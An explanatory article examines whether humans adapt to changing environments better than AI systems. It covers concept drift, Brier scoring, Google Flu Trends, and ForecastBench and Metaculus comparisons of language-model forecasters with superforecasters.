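# Do people still adapt to a changing world better than AI systems?

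## Changing environments and the claim that people handle them better

An environment is stationary if its regularities stay the same over time, and nonstationary if they change, so that patterns in past data may stop holding. The throws of a die are stationary, while share prices, influenza and the tactics of a rival football team are not. The difference matters for artificial intelligence because an AI system learns from past data, which may no longer resemble the conditions it works in. It also underlies a long-standing claim that machines do better in stationary environments and people do better in nonstationary ones.

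*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the strict definition from probability theory, under which a series of observations is stationary if shifting it forward or back in time leaves all its probabilities unchanged. Weather would be stationary only if a dry Monday followed by a wet Tuesday were equally likely in every week of every year. It fails that test, but partly for a harmless reason, since anyone can foresee that summer will be hotter than winter. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) therefore uses "drift" only for changes that nobody could foresee, which are the ones that cause trouble for any forecaster.

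### Four kinds of change

Suppose a model predicts an outcome, y, from observed facts, X. Its performance depends on how often each set of facts occurs, P(X), and how likely each outcome is given those facts, P(y|X). The product of these two probabilities is the probability of seeing those facts with that outcome. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses this split to sort changes by their source.

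Sometimes the inputs change but the correct answers stay the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. It should still identify a pedestrian as a pedestrian, but it was trained on few such images.

Concept drift is a change in P(y|X), meaning that the same facts now lead to a different outcome. For example, a dry cough in a traveller from northern Italy suggested COVID-19 in March 2020 but not in March 2019. Lu and colleagues apply the term to any change in the joint probability of X and y, while *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reserves it for a change in P(y|X). The narrower sense is more useful for comparing people with machines because it isolates the cases where a correct old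 answer becomes wrong. Such drift can be sudden, gradual or recurring. Lu and colleagues point out that when an old pattern returns, the task is to find the matching past pattern quickly, which depends more on good memory than on fast learning.

Wholly new situations are a separate problem. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes test cases that belong to classes absent from the training data. A classifier trained only to sort cats from dogs will label a fox as one or the other, because those are its only possible outputs.

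Finally, an environment can change because people react to the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) separates changes that come from outside, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients, from changes caused by the model's own use. One of its examples is a model that predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. A patient who learns that "high-risk" cases receive extra care may exaggerate symptoms at the discharge interview. Even when nobody is gaming the model, a high-risk prediction turns out false if doctors act on it and the follow-up care keeps the patient at home. In a game or a market, the reaction is deliberate, and the other side looks for whatever the model does badly.

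Doing well under one of these changes is weak evidence of doing well under the others. Wibowo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms in small grid worlds, changing one component at a time, such as the starting positions or the rewards. The algorithms' ranking depended on which component changed, and none was best in every case. They conclude that any claim of robustness should specify the change it refers to. They also distinguish changes that happen between training and use from changes that happen during use. Both points apply equally to claims about people. For example, someone who follows the news closely may be slow to notice that the rule of a card game has changed.

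### How a finished AI system keeps up

The claim has an obvious basis in how developers build large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. Training on an enormous body of text sets the model's weights, which are billions of learned numbers. That text runs up to a date called the model's knowledge cutoff. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, however many people use the model. A person who reads today's newspaper will still know the main story next week, but a model with fixed weights and nothing else retains nothing from what it reads in use.

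In most AI systems now, developers surround the model with software, called a harness, that controls the model's input, memory and available actions. Between them, the harness and the developers can update a system in four ways.

Retrieval supplies facts that postdate the cutoff. The harness fetches documents or data, such as today's news, and places them in the model's input. Through in-context learning, the model can adapt to information in that input while its weights stay the same. For example, given ten recent outcomes that follow a new rule, it may apply the rule to the eleventh. This adaptation lasts only while the examples remain in the input. To extend it, the harness can save the model's notes on earlier attempts and supply them again later, but the notes may be wrong or the model may not use them. The remaining way to adapt is to change the weights, by retraining the model or replacing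 it with a new release, though retraining can damage older skills.

Smaller prediction systems have long retrained themselves automatically. Lu and colleagues describe one of the most cited techniques, the Drift Detection Method, which tracks the error rate of the model in use. If errors rise to a warning level, the program starts building a new model while the old one keeps making predictions. If they rise further, to a drift level, the new model takes over. The method's weakness is that it detects a change only after mistakes have accumulated, and only where somebody supplies the true outcomes.

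A model's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed. Answering questions from memory about events after its cutoff is a very different test for a language model from answering them with a search engine and a page of notes. If people outperform the model on one of these tests, that is little evidence that they would outperform it on the other.

### What it costs not to adapt

Comparing how well people and AI systems adapt requires a measure. For forecasts, this is usually the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

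A hypothetical forecaster gives a weekly probability that a port will close. The port closes in 20% of weeks, and the forecaster says 20%. The score is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 in a week when the port closes and 0.2² = 0.04 in a week when it stays open, so the expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Then a labour dispute raises the true rate to 60%. If the forecaster stays at 20%, the expected score becomes 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.40, compared with 0.24 for a colleague who moves to 60%.

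In general, with a forecast p and a true rate q, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability.

| Forecast | True rate | Expected score | Due to chance | Due to the wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

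Of the stuck forecaster's score of 0.40, 0.16 comes from failing to adapt and 0.24 from chance. The colleague made no error, but their score also worsened after the dispute began, from 0.16 to 0.24, because the port became harder to predict. A rise in someone's Brier score after an upheaval therefore does not prove that they adapted poorly.

Because the error is squared, moving only halfway, to 40%, removes three quarters of the avoidable loss, leaving (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.04. A forecaster who overreacts and jumps to 100% scores 0.40, the same as one who never moved. Adapting well means moving by the right amount, and a forecaster who reacts strongly to every piece of news will score worse whenever the news turns out to be noise.

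### Where the claim comes from

The oldest version of this claim is a concession by the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who mostly argued the other side. His *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared clinicians' judgements with simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas generally did at least as well. Whether a formula could apply to an individual was then in dispute. Meehl quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who objected that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Meehl did not accept the objection in general but allowed for a special case. If a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible person would disregard the formula.

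The broken leg has been the standard illustration ever since of what people can do and formulas cannot. The observer in the story has an advantage because the formula never received a key fact, as broken legs are too rare to have been included in it. If a system has the same fact and can use it, the story no longer shows any difference in ability. A formula with three fixed inputs could not use the fact, but a language model with retrieval can read about the leg.

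A second source is the distinction the psychologist Robin Hogarth drew in 2001 between kind and wicked learning environments. Feedback is plentiful and accurate in a kind environment, and poor, misleading or missing in a wicked one. Hogarth illustrated a wicked environment with an early twentieth-century New York physician who had a reputation for spotting typhoid fever early by feeling patients' tongues. The physician's forecasts always came true because the physician's unwashed hands were spreading the disease.

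Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) made the idea more exact in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*. They call an environment wicked when the setting in which a person learns differs systematically from the setting in which the person applies the lesson. For example, a personnel manager has found that a test predicts job performance but does not realise that the best candidates have stopped applying. Environments that change over time are probably wicked by this definition, though they can be kind if experience reveals the pattern of change, as it does with the seasons.

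Hogarth and colleagues found that wicked environments mislead human intuition. They add that people tend to assume by default that the present matches what they learned. Their work offers little support for later popular writing that uses the distinction between kind and wicked environments to assign kind problems, such as chess, to computers and wicked ones to people. Writers who make this claim attribute to machines the same default assumption that Hogarth and colleagues describe in people.

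Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, makes a version of the claim that does compare people with machines. *Psychological AI* (Gigerenzer, 2023) starts from an old distinction in decision theory between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, as in a lottery, people know all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, they don't have a complete list of what could happen, because the situation can change in unexpected ways. Gigerenzer derives from this what he calls the stable-world principle, which holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, whereas human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty, whether data are plentiful or scarce.

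According to Gigerenzer, people handle change by using heuristics, rules of thumb that ignore most of the available information. One is recency, which means relying on the latest event. Psychologists often treat it as a bias, and in a stable world it may be one. Gigerenzer counters with the example of a parent who must choose between letting a child swim in a river and letting it climb trees. Past records show one accident in the river and a dozen falls from trees, but yesterday a crocodile ate the neighbour's child in the river. Adding one case barely changes the averages, yet the parent has good reason to think that the river has changed.

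In *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, an interview for the analytics company Fractal, Gigerenzer advises anyone offered an AI application in an uncertain situation to keep away from it and solve the problem themselves.

### Google Flu Trends

Gigerenzer's main example is a service that Google launched in 2008 to estimate, from search queries, the share of visits to American doctors that were due to flu-like illness. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) came out with a delay, whereas search data were available immediately. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) report in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* that Google's engineers picked 45 variables out of 50 million search queries and fitted them to data from 2003 to 2007. On the following year's data, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's.

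Swine flu arrived out of season in the spring of 2009, and Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from searches, underestimated it for months because it had learned that flu comes in winter. Engineers then raised the number of variables to about 160. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, at times by more than half. This was probably due partly to concept drift, a change in the relationship between searches and flu. Healthy people looked up flu out of curiosity after alarming news reports, and Google kept altering its search page in ways that changed what users typed. Google updated the model two more times and closed the service in 2015.

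Katsikopoulos and colleagues then tested a very simple forecast, that this week's share of visits for flu will equal last week's official figure. Over all the weeks with available Google estimates, from March 2007 to August 2015, this rule missed by 0.20 percentage points on average, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. Those figures use the CDC's final numbers, which nobody had at the time. With the numbers the CDC first issued, the gap was smaller, at 0.27 against 0.42.

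Katsikopoulos and colleagues attribute much of the latest-figure rule's win to its simplicity, because a rule with nothing to fit cannot fit the past too closely. The Oxford economist Jennifer Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2021), credits the rule's adaptability instead. Suppose the normal level of flu visits jumps from 2% to 5%. A model built around the old average will be about three points too low every week until someone discovers the shift and updates it. The latest-figure rule will be three points too low only once, because the next week it starts from 5%. But the rule also carries each week's random variation into the next forecast, and it always lags behind an epidemic that is growing exponentially. Castle adds that a highly complex method won a recent large forecasting competition, so complexity alone does not rule out good forecasts.

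One result in the paper by Katsikopoulos and colleagues favours Castle. They also tested a rule that copies the figure from the same time a year earlier. It is as simple as the recency rule, since it uses one number and needs no fitting, but its average error was 0.73 points, almost twice Google's. The two rules differ in the age of the number they copy. The advantage of fresh data also shrinks as forecasts reach further ahead. Gigerenzer reports a comparison in which no complex model beat recency one to two weeks ahead, but a neural network predicted best at three to four weeks.

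Whichever explanation is right, the contest was between two algorithms, with no human forecaster. The result favours a simple rule over a complicated one, but it does not show that human judgement would have beaten either. Psychology inspired the rule, but a spreadsheet can apply it. Gigerenzer's article also describes a simple score that outperformed professional judges at predicting whether defendants awaiting trial would fail to appear in court, a task he regards as full of uncertainty. Researchers built the score from two facts, the defendant's age and the number of earlier failures to appear, and it matched machine-learning models that used 64.

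The flu comparison was also uneven because the winning rule used the previous week's official count, while Google's model used searches. Google made a poor choice in relying on searches, but part of the rule's win, as with the broken leg, came from having better information.

### What a fair test needs

The claim matters for AI oversight because one common argument for keeping people in charge assumes that they will notice and correct a machine's errors when conditions change. If people don't adapt better than AI systems, human oversight has to be justified on other grounds.

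A fair test has to give both sides the same questions and the same information. In the port example, two faultless forecasters scored 0.16 and 0.24 only because one faced a less predictable world. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout include the requirement of equal information in their "golden rule of predictive modelling", which is that statistical rules predict social outcomes at least as reliably as human experts given the same evidence, and usually more reliably. A fair test also has to specify which people it includes, because "humans" may mean volunteers recruited online, professionals in the field, or a handful of forecasters with outstanding records, and a system that beats one of these groups may lose to another.

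## ForecastBench: language models against superforecasters

In forecasting tournaments, people estimate the probabilities of future outcomes, such as election results, casualties in a war or next month's inflation. Superforecasters are people who were unusually accurate in past tournaments, so if anyone adapts to a changing world better than an AI system, they should. Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts, believes they do. Its April 2026 article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, quotes the company's Warren Hatch as saying that when data are sparse and the environment is in flux, "machines are backward looking by definition".

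The main test of this view is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The Institute describes it as the only benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. The superforecasters led for about two years. In July 2026 the Institute reported that several AI systems had probably caught up, but Good Judgment and others dispute what that result means.

### Why the questions are about the future

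The quick way to test an AI forecaster is to ask it about past events without revealing the outcomes, but the model may remember an outcome if the event happened before its knowledge cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of asking whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023, which is a memory test for any model trained on later news. Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not work, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus.

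A model that finished training before an event can still find the outcome through search. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used Google's date filter on 393 questions with known outcomes to fetch only pages from before each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. Some website owners had updated old pages, so a missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023. A 2016 article had a box of related stories that included a missile launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

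To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues gave pages on 93 of the questions to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose knowledge cutoff came before the events. With clean pages, it scored 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. With the pages that leaked the most, it scored 0.108.

Even a genuinely old page can hint at later events, because today's search engine ranks the results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. The top results featured conflict in the Middle East, although the date became linked with the Israel-Hamas war only in 2023. Careful filtering makes leaks rarer but does not eliminate them. In *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasters on past events, 137 of 10,000 search results that passed the filter still contained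 facts from after the cutoff.

### How ForecastBench works

The Institute avoids both kinds of leak by asking only about events whose outcomes nobody knows when forecasters answer. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A program collects questions from nine sources every night and releases a new set every two weeks. AI teams have 24 hours to return their probabilities, and the program calculates Brier scores as the outcomes come in.

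Half of the questions in a current set are dataset questions, which the program writes by filling in a template from a statistical series. One from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its 30-day average over the previous year. Forecasters give up to eight probabilities for each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead.

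The other half are market questions, which come from four platforms where people bet on events or publish probabilities. One was whether American health officials would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. Entrants also see the platform's probability for the event, recorded ten days before the deadline. On a betting site, this is the price of a contract that pays out if the event happens, and "price" below means the probability on any of the four platforms. The two types of question count equally in the overall score.

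All the human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024. Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters and gave each person 20 questions from a set of 200. The superforecasters had nine days, and from about halfway through they could see and discuss one another's forecasts. An average of about eight superforecasters answered each question, and the median of their answers became the human baseline.

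### The superforecasters' lead

The superforecasters scored 0.096 in that round, against 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the superforecasters and the model were equally accurate, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times (p < 0.001). The model was given the prices on the market questions, and the best score by a model without them was 0.136. Giving the models recent news articles did not improve their forecasts.

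After July 2024, only the AI entrants forecast new questions. Unadjusted Brier scores depend partly on how predictable the questions are, as in the port example, so the Institute adjusts them for difficulty. It measures the difficulty of a market question by the squared error of the market price on the day of the deadline.

Suppose the market price was 30% and the event happened. The market's error is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. A forecaster who said 40% has an error of 0.36, which is 0.13 better than the market. On an easier question, the price was 95% and the event also happened, so the market's error is 0.0025. A forecaster who said 90% has an error of 0.01, which is 0.0075 worse than the market. The Institute averages these differences and adds back the average difficulty of all the questions to put the result on the scale of an ordinary Brier score. Dataset questions have no price, so a statistical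 model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported an adjusted score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions, so the comparison relied on other models that had been on the leaderboard in between.

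By January 2026 the gap was 0.017. Outside entries from Elon Musk's company xAI and a smaller company, Cassi AI, shared second place. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds extended the trend in a straight line in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* and expected parity in November 2026. In March, after putting the leaderboard on a new scale, they moved the date to May 2027 in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The new scale, called the Brier Index, is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

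### Cassi's system and the July 2026 result

AI systems likely matched the superforecasters before both dates. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no clear difference between the superforecasters and several AI entries, led by Cassi's system.

Bastani and colleagues had described an earlier version in January. Cassi's program breaks a question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them. It retrieves current web pages and discards outdated or irrelevant ones. Several language models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in that version) each make a forecast from the remaining material, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives a final probability. On market questions, if this probability is far from the market price, a model reviews it and may change it. This review improved the score by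 almost 0.01. According to the Institute, the July version had the same overall design but gathered and organised information better.

No step in this process retrains a model, so the system keeps up with events through retrieval and in-context learning. xAI's entry in January did the same with a much simpler method. The company gave its Grok model web search, search on the social network X and a programming tool, ran it eight times and averaged the forecasts.

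The Institute estimated that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time (a p-value of 0.41). The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually call a difference significant only when the p-value is below 0.05.

A p-value of 0.41 is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two sides were equal, not the probability that they are equal. A fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses 38% of the time, so getting six heads is no reason to call a coin biased. But a coin that favours heads would give that result even more often, and only more tosses could separate the two possibilities. ForecastBench has no more superforecaster results to draw on. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had produced an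 outcome by August 2026, and these count for half of their overall score. A sample that small could easily miss a modest advantage for either side.

The Institute also reported that Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time it had reported this of an AI system. But the confidence intervals overlap widely, and the Institute considers the results more consistent with AI matching people than with AI outperforming them.

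Some superforecasters had expected a result like this and discounted it in advance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* cites one who pointed out that with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually pass the human score by chance. Events in spring 2026 fit this description well. In March, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, and by April three of them had fallen back. Luck is a weaker explanation for July, when 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard.

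### Forecasts made two years apart

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July report, compares ForecastBench to a race that the superforecasters left two years ago. The AI systems keep improving, while the human score dates from 2024. The Institute concedes that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

The human forecasts are older, and how much this distorts the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. The comparison would be unfair to the superforecasters if, for example, later entrants received questions on which it was easier to beat the market. Dominus (2026) checked this for market questions in *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis from August. Forecasters in general do better against the market when the price is close to 50%, but correcting for the mix of questions that the superforecasters faced only changes their average difference from the market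 from −0.0173 to −0.0179, where a negative number means they beat the market. No similar check exists for dataset questions. Good Judgment objects that AI developers can now prepare for these because the templates and data sources are public, whereas the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time.

Published scores are also comparable only if they come from the same day. On market questions, the superforecasters' Brier Index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus attributes the fall to the average difficulty of the whole question pool, which had risen by more than a third.

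*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) instead tests an AI system, built by the researchers at Bridgewater AIA Labs, on the questions that the superforecasters answered in 2024. Ten AI agents separately search the news and make forecasts. A supervising agent runs further searches to settle their disagreements, and replaces the average forecast if it is highly confident in a better one. Because language models tend to keep their answers too close to 50%, a formula then moves the result further away, so that 70% becomes 81%. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters 0.1110, a difference too small to be significant.

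This design removes the problem of different questions but brings back the risk of leakage, since many of the outcomes were already public. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of the search results leaked later information. When they removed every forecast their leak detector flagged, the score changed only from 0.1159 to 0.1161 (both without the last two steps). However, the detector missed 9 of 25 leaks in a sample they checked by hand. The final formula is another reason for caution, because the system scored 0.1125 without it, slightly worse than the superforecasters, and Alur and colleagues did not apply it to the human forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* does not accept claims of parity from tests on past events, though it considers this test the most careful.

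Alur and colleagues also ran a small live test in August 2025, where leakage was impossible. On 64 betting markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.1002 and the market price 0.1111, again too close to tell which was better. Without search, the system scored 0.3609, much worse than always saying 50%, so its ability to handle new events depended almost entirely on search.

### Copying the market price

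The Institute gives particular weight to market questions because they often require judgement about novel, one-off events. But every entrant is given the market price for these questions, which is a strong hint. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts were exact copies. Good Judgment complains that the July report did not examine whether the newer systems do the same.

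Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price on the day of the deadline. This was slightly harder to beat than the price available for the entries, which was ten days older and a little less accurate. With so many entries, a few will beat the market by luck, so Dominus used a correction that limits the share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

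The superforecasters are among those that did not pass. Dominus argues that they and Cassi's system should be considered separately, because other people had singled them out before the analysis began. When tested individually, the superforecasters beat the price by 0.017 (p = 0.017) and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 (p = 0.004). These are the two best results among the 527, and Dominus calculates that luck alone could produce about two such results.

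| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown to entrants | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day of the deadline | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Copying market prices cannot by itself explain Cassi's result, because a system that only copied them would have scored about 71, or 72 with up-to-date prices. Access to prices also gave Cassi no special advantage over the superforecasters, who saw them too. One superforecaster wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

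The table shows how much the test models' scores depend on the market price, which reflects how a crowd of traders has already responded to the news. Given this price, the Institute's models improve from little better than guessing to a respectable score. A high score on market questions is therefore evidence that a forecaster can improve on the crowd's response to events, but much weaker evidence that the forecaster could follow events without the crowd.

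Alur and colleagues tested their system without giving it market prices and blocked it from the main betting sites. On ForecastBench's 76 market questions from 2024, it scored 0.085, better than the market price at 0.096 (lower is better). On a harder set of 1,610 questions from busy betting markets, it scored 0.126, worse than the price at 0.111. A weighted average of the system's forecasts and the prices scored 0.106 on the harder set, better than either alone, so the forecasts contained information that was missing from the prices.

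### Teams, updates and the choice of questions

More broadly, Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench never measured superforecasters at their best, saying they worked largely alone and did little updating. That is not quite accurate, because Karger and colleagues gave them a period of discussion. But Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16 people to a question, and they revise their forecasts as news arrives.

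ForecastBench's main limitation for judging who adapts better is that it collects only one round of forecasts on each question. It therefore measures whether forecasters have taken in the news up to the deadline, but not how quickly or by how much they revise when the situation changes. The scores also don't separate questions where an old pattern broke down from those where it held. About half of the market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0 or 100, so the traders consider them almost settled. Good Judgment adds that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are about sports statistics.

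Good Judgment considers a *Financial Times* test better. It compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. By Good Judgment's account, the AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market prices in its reasoning, whereas superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters gave it a probability of 100%, while the market's figure was in the low 90s and the AI system's was for a time below 90%.

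That example proves little by itself. A forecast of 92% on an event that happens scores 0.0064, so the superforecasters' certainty improved their score by less than a hundredth of a point. If the Fed had left rates alone, they would have received a penalty of a full point. The *Financial Times* also tested its system on past decisions, although it used controls against leakage.

In another of Good Judgment's examples, which bears more directly on adaptation, futures prices swung towards a halt in the Fed's rate rises when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI system anchored to market prices cannot hold steady like this, because its forecasts move whenever the market does. This may be true of the system in the newspaper's test, but it applies less well to Cassi's system, which beat the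 market price. Unless that result was luck, the system must have done more than follow the price.

Good Judgment and the AI forecasting companies have a commercial interest in the answer. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville (2026) judged in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the models had come close, but was by then working with an AI forecasting company.

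### The superforecaster round of fall 2026

The Institute has promised a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026 to replace the 2024 forecasts, but it had published no results by early December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), written in November after conversations with the Institute's staff, still relies on the July report for its claim that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on ForecastBench. Live contests on shared questions are consistent with parity. In the latest one, professional forecasters finished ahead of AI systems, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the margin was far from statistically significant.

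According to Alexander, the experts still expect the best superforecasters to beat AI systems at conditional forecasts, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a certain party won an election. About a year earlier, the Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions, and it is preparing a new test.

Alexander writes that the top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year.

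## Metaculus tournaments: bots and professional forecasters on the same questions

ForecastBench has to compare human forecasts from 2024 with AI forecasts on newer questions. Metaculus avoids this problem in its FutureEval tournaments, where ten professional forecasters and a group of AI bots answer the same questions over the same few days. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts.

Professional forecasters clearly beat the bots in three of the first four seasons, the last of them in mid-2025. They finished ahead again in spring and summer 2026, but by margins that could easily be due to chance.

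### How the tournament works

A bot in these tournaments is a program, usually built around one or more language models, that reads a question, looks up recent news and submits a forecast. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the season from January to April 2026, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. The questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May (it was). Bots had 90 minutes to answer each new question. The outcomes were not yet known, so bots could not have found them in their training data or in the news.

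Metaculus also gave about a third of the questions, chosen at random, to ten of its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their records on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. This partly addresses Good Judgment's complaint that the superforecasters in ForecastBench worked largely alone. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes of the three days, so both groups had access to nearly the same news. But a Pro who answered on the first day and never returned to the question would have missed the latest developments.

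The two sides were not completely independent. Some of the questions also ran on the public Metaculus site, where a bot or a Pro may have found other people's forecasts. The Pros may also have used AI. De Neufville writes that top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the Pros did so, the human baseline measures experts working with AI, who may forecast better than they would without it.

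### Teams and head-to-head scores

Metaculus combines the forecasts on each side into a team forecast. To choose the bot team, it ranked the bots on the questions that only bots answered and took the top ten. Choosing them by their scores on the questions shared with the Pros would have rewarded luck on those questions. Cassi's bot came sixth across all questions but did not make the team.

For a yes-or-no question, the team forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. With ten members, that is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth highest. For multiple-choice questions, Metaculus takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For numeric questions, each member gives a probability distribution over the possible values, and the team forecast is the average of these distributions.

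The head-to-head score on a question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pro team gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means the Pros did better. Suppose the bots give a 60% chance that a parliament will pass its budget by Friday, and the Pros give 75%. If the budget passes, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75) = −22. If it fails, they score 100 × ln(0.40/0.25) = +47, because they gave failure a 40% chance and the Pros gave it 25%.

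If the Pros' 75% was exactly right, the bots' expected score was 0.75 × (−22) + 0.25 × 47, or about −5. But the bots would still win a quarter of the time, by a large margin, so a real difference in skill is hard to detect without many questions.

### The scores since 2024

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
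| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 (calculated from p = 0.935) |

On yes-or-no questions, an average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 57% where the Pros gave 70%. With an average of −1.25, the bots would have given 69% where the Pros gave 70%.

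The bots showed no sign of catching up in the first year, and in Q2 2025 the Pros' lead was far too large to be luck (p = 0.00001, according to Metaculus). The gap then almost closed, but the intervals in the table are too wide to tell whether the bots improved steadily after mid-2025 or all at once, and there is no Pro comparison for fall 2025.

The spring result came from 99 questions. The lower end of its interval, −4.87, is about the size of the expected loss in the budget example, so the Pros may still have had a modest advantage. The upper end means the bots could also have had a small advantage. Wilson reports that the further change in summer was also not statistically significant (p = 0.784). The summer score is closer to zero, but its interval is wider, so it is weaker evidence that the two sides are close.

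The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but the average scores were nearly level because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins than the Pros' wins. A forecaster can win most questions and still be less accurate. If an event has a true probability of 90%, someone who says 95% will beat someone who says 90% nine times out of ten, by about 5 points each time. The tenth time, the event doesn't happen and the overconfident forecaster loses by 69 points, which outweighs all the gains.

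### Where the bots' improvement came from

Part of the improvement came from better software around the language models. Metaculus enters its own bots, which all use the same short prompt with different language models. The best of these came second of 96 in Q2 2025, 14th of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026, as outside developers overtook them with more elaborate software. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several kinds of research in parallel before it forecasts, and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question.

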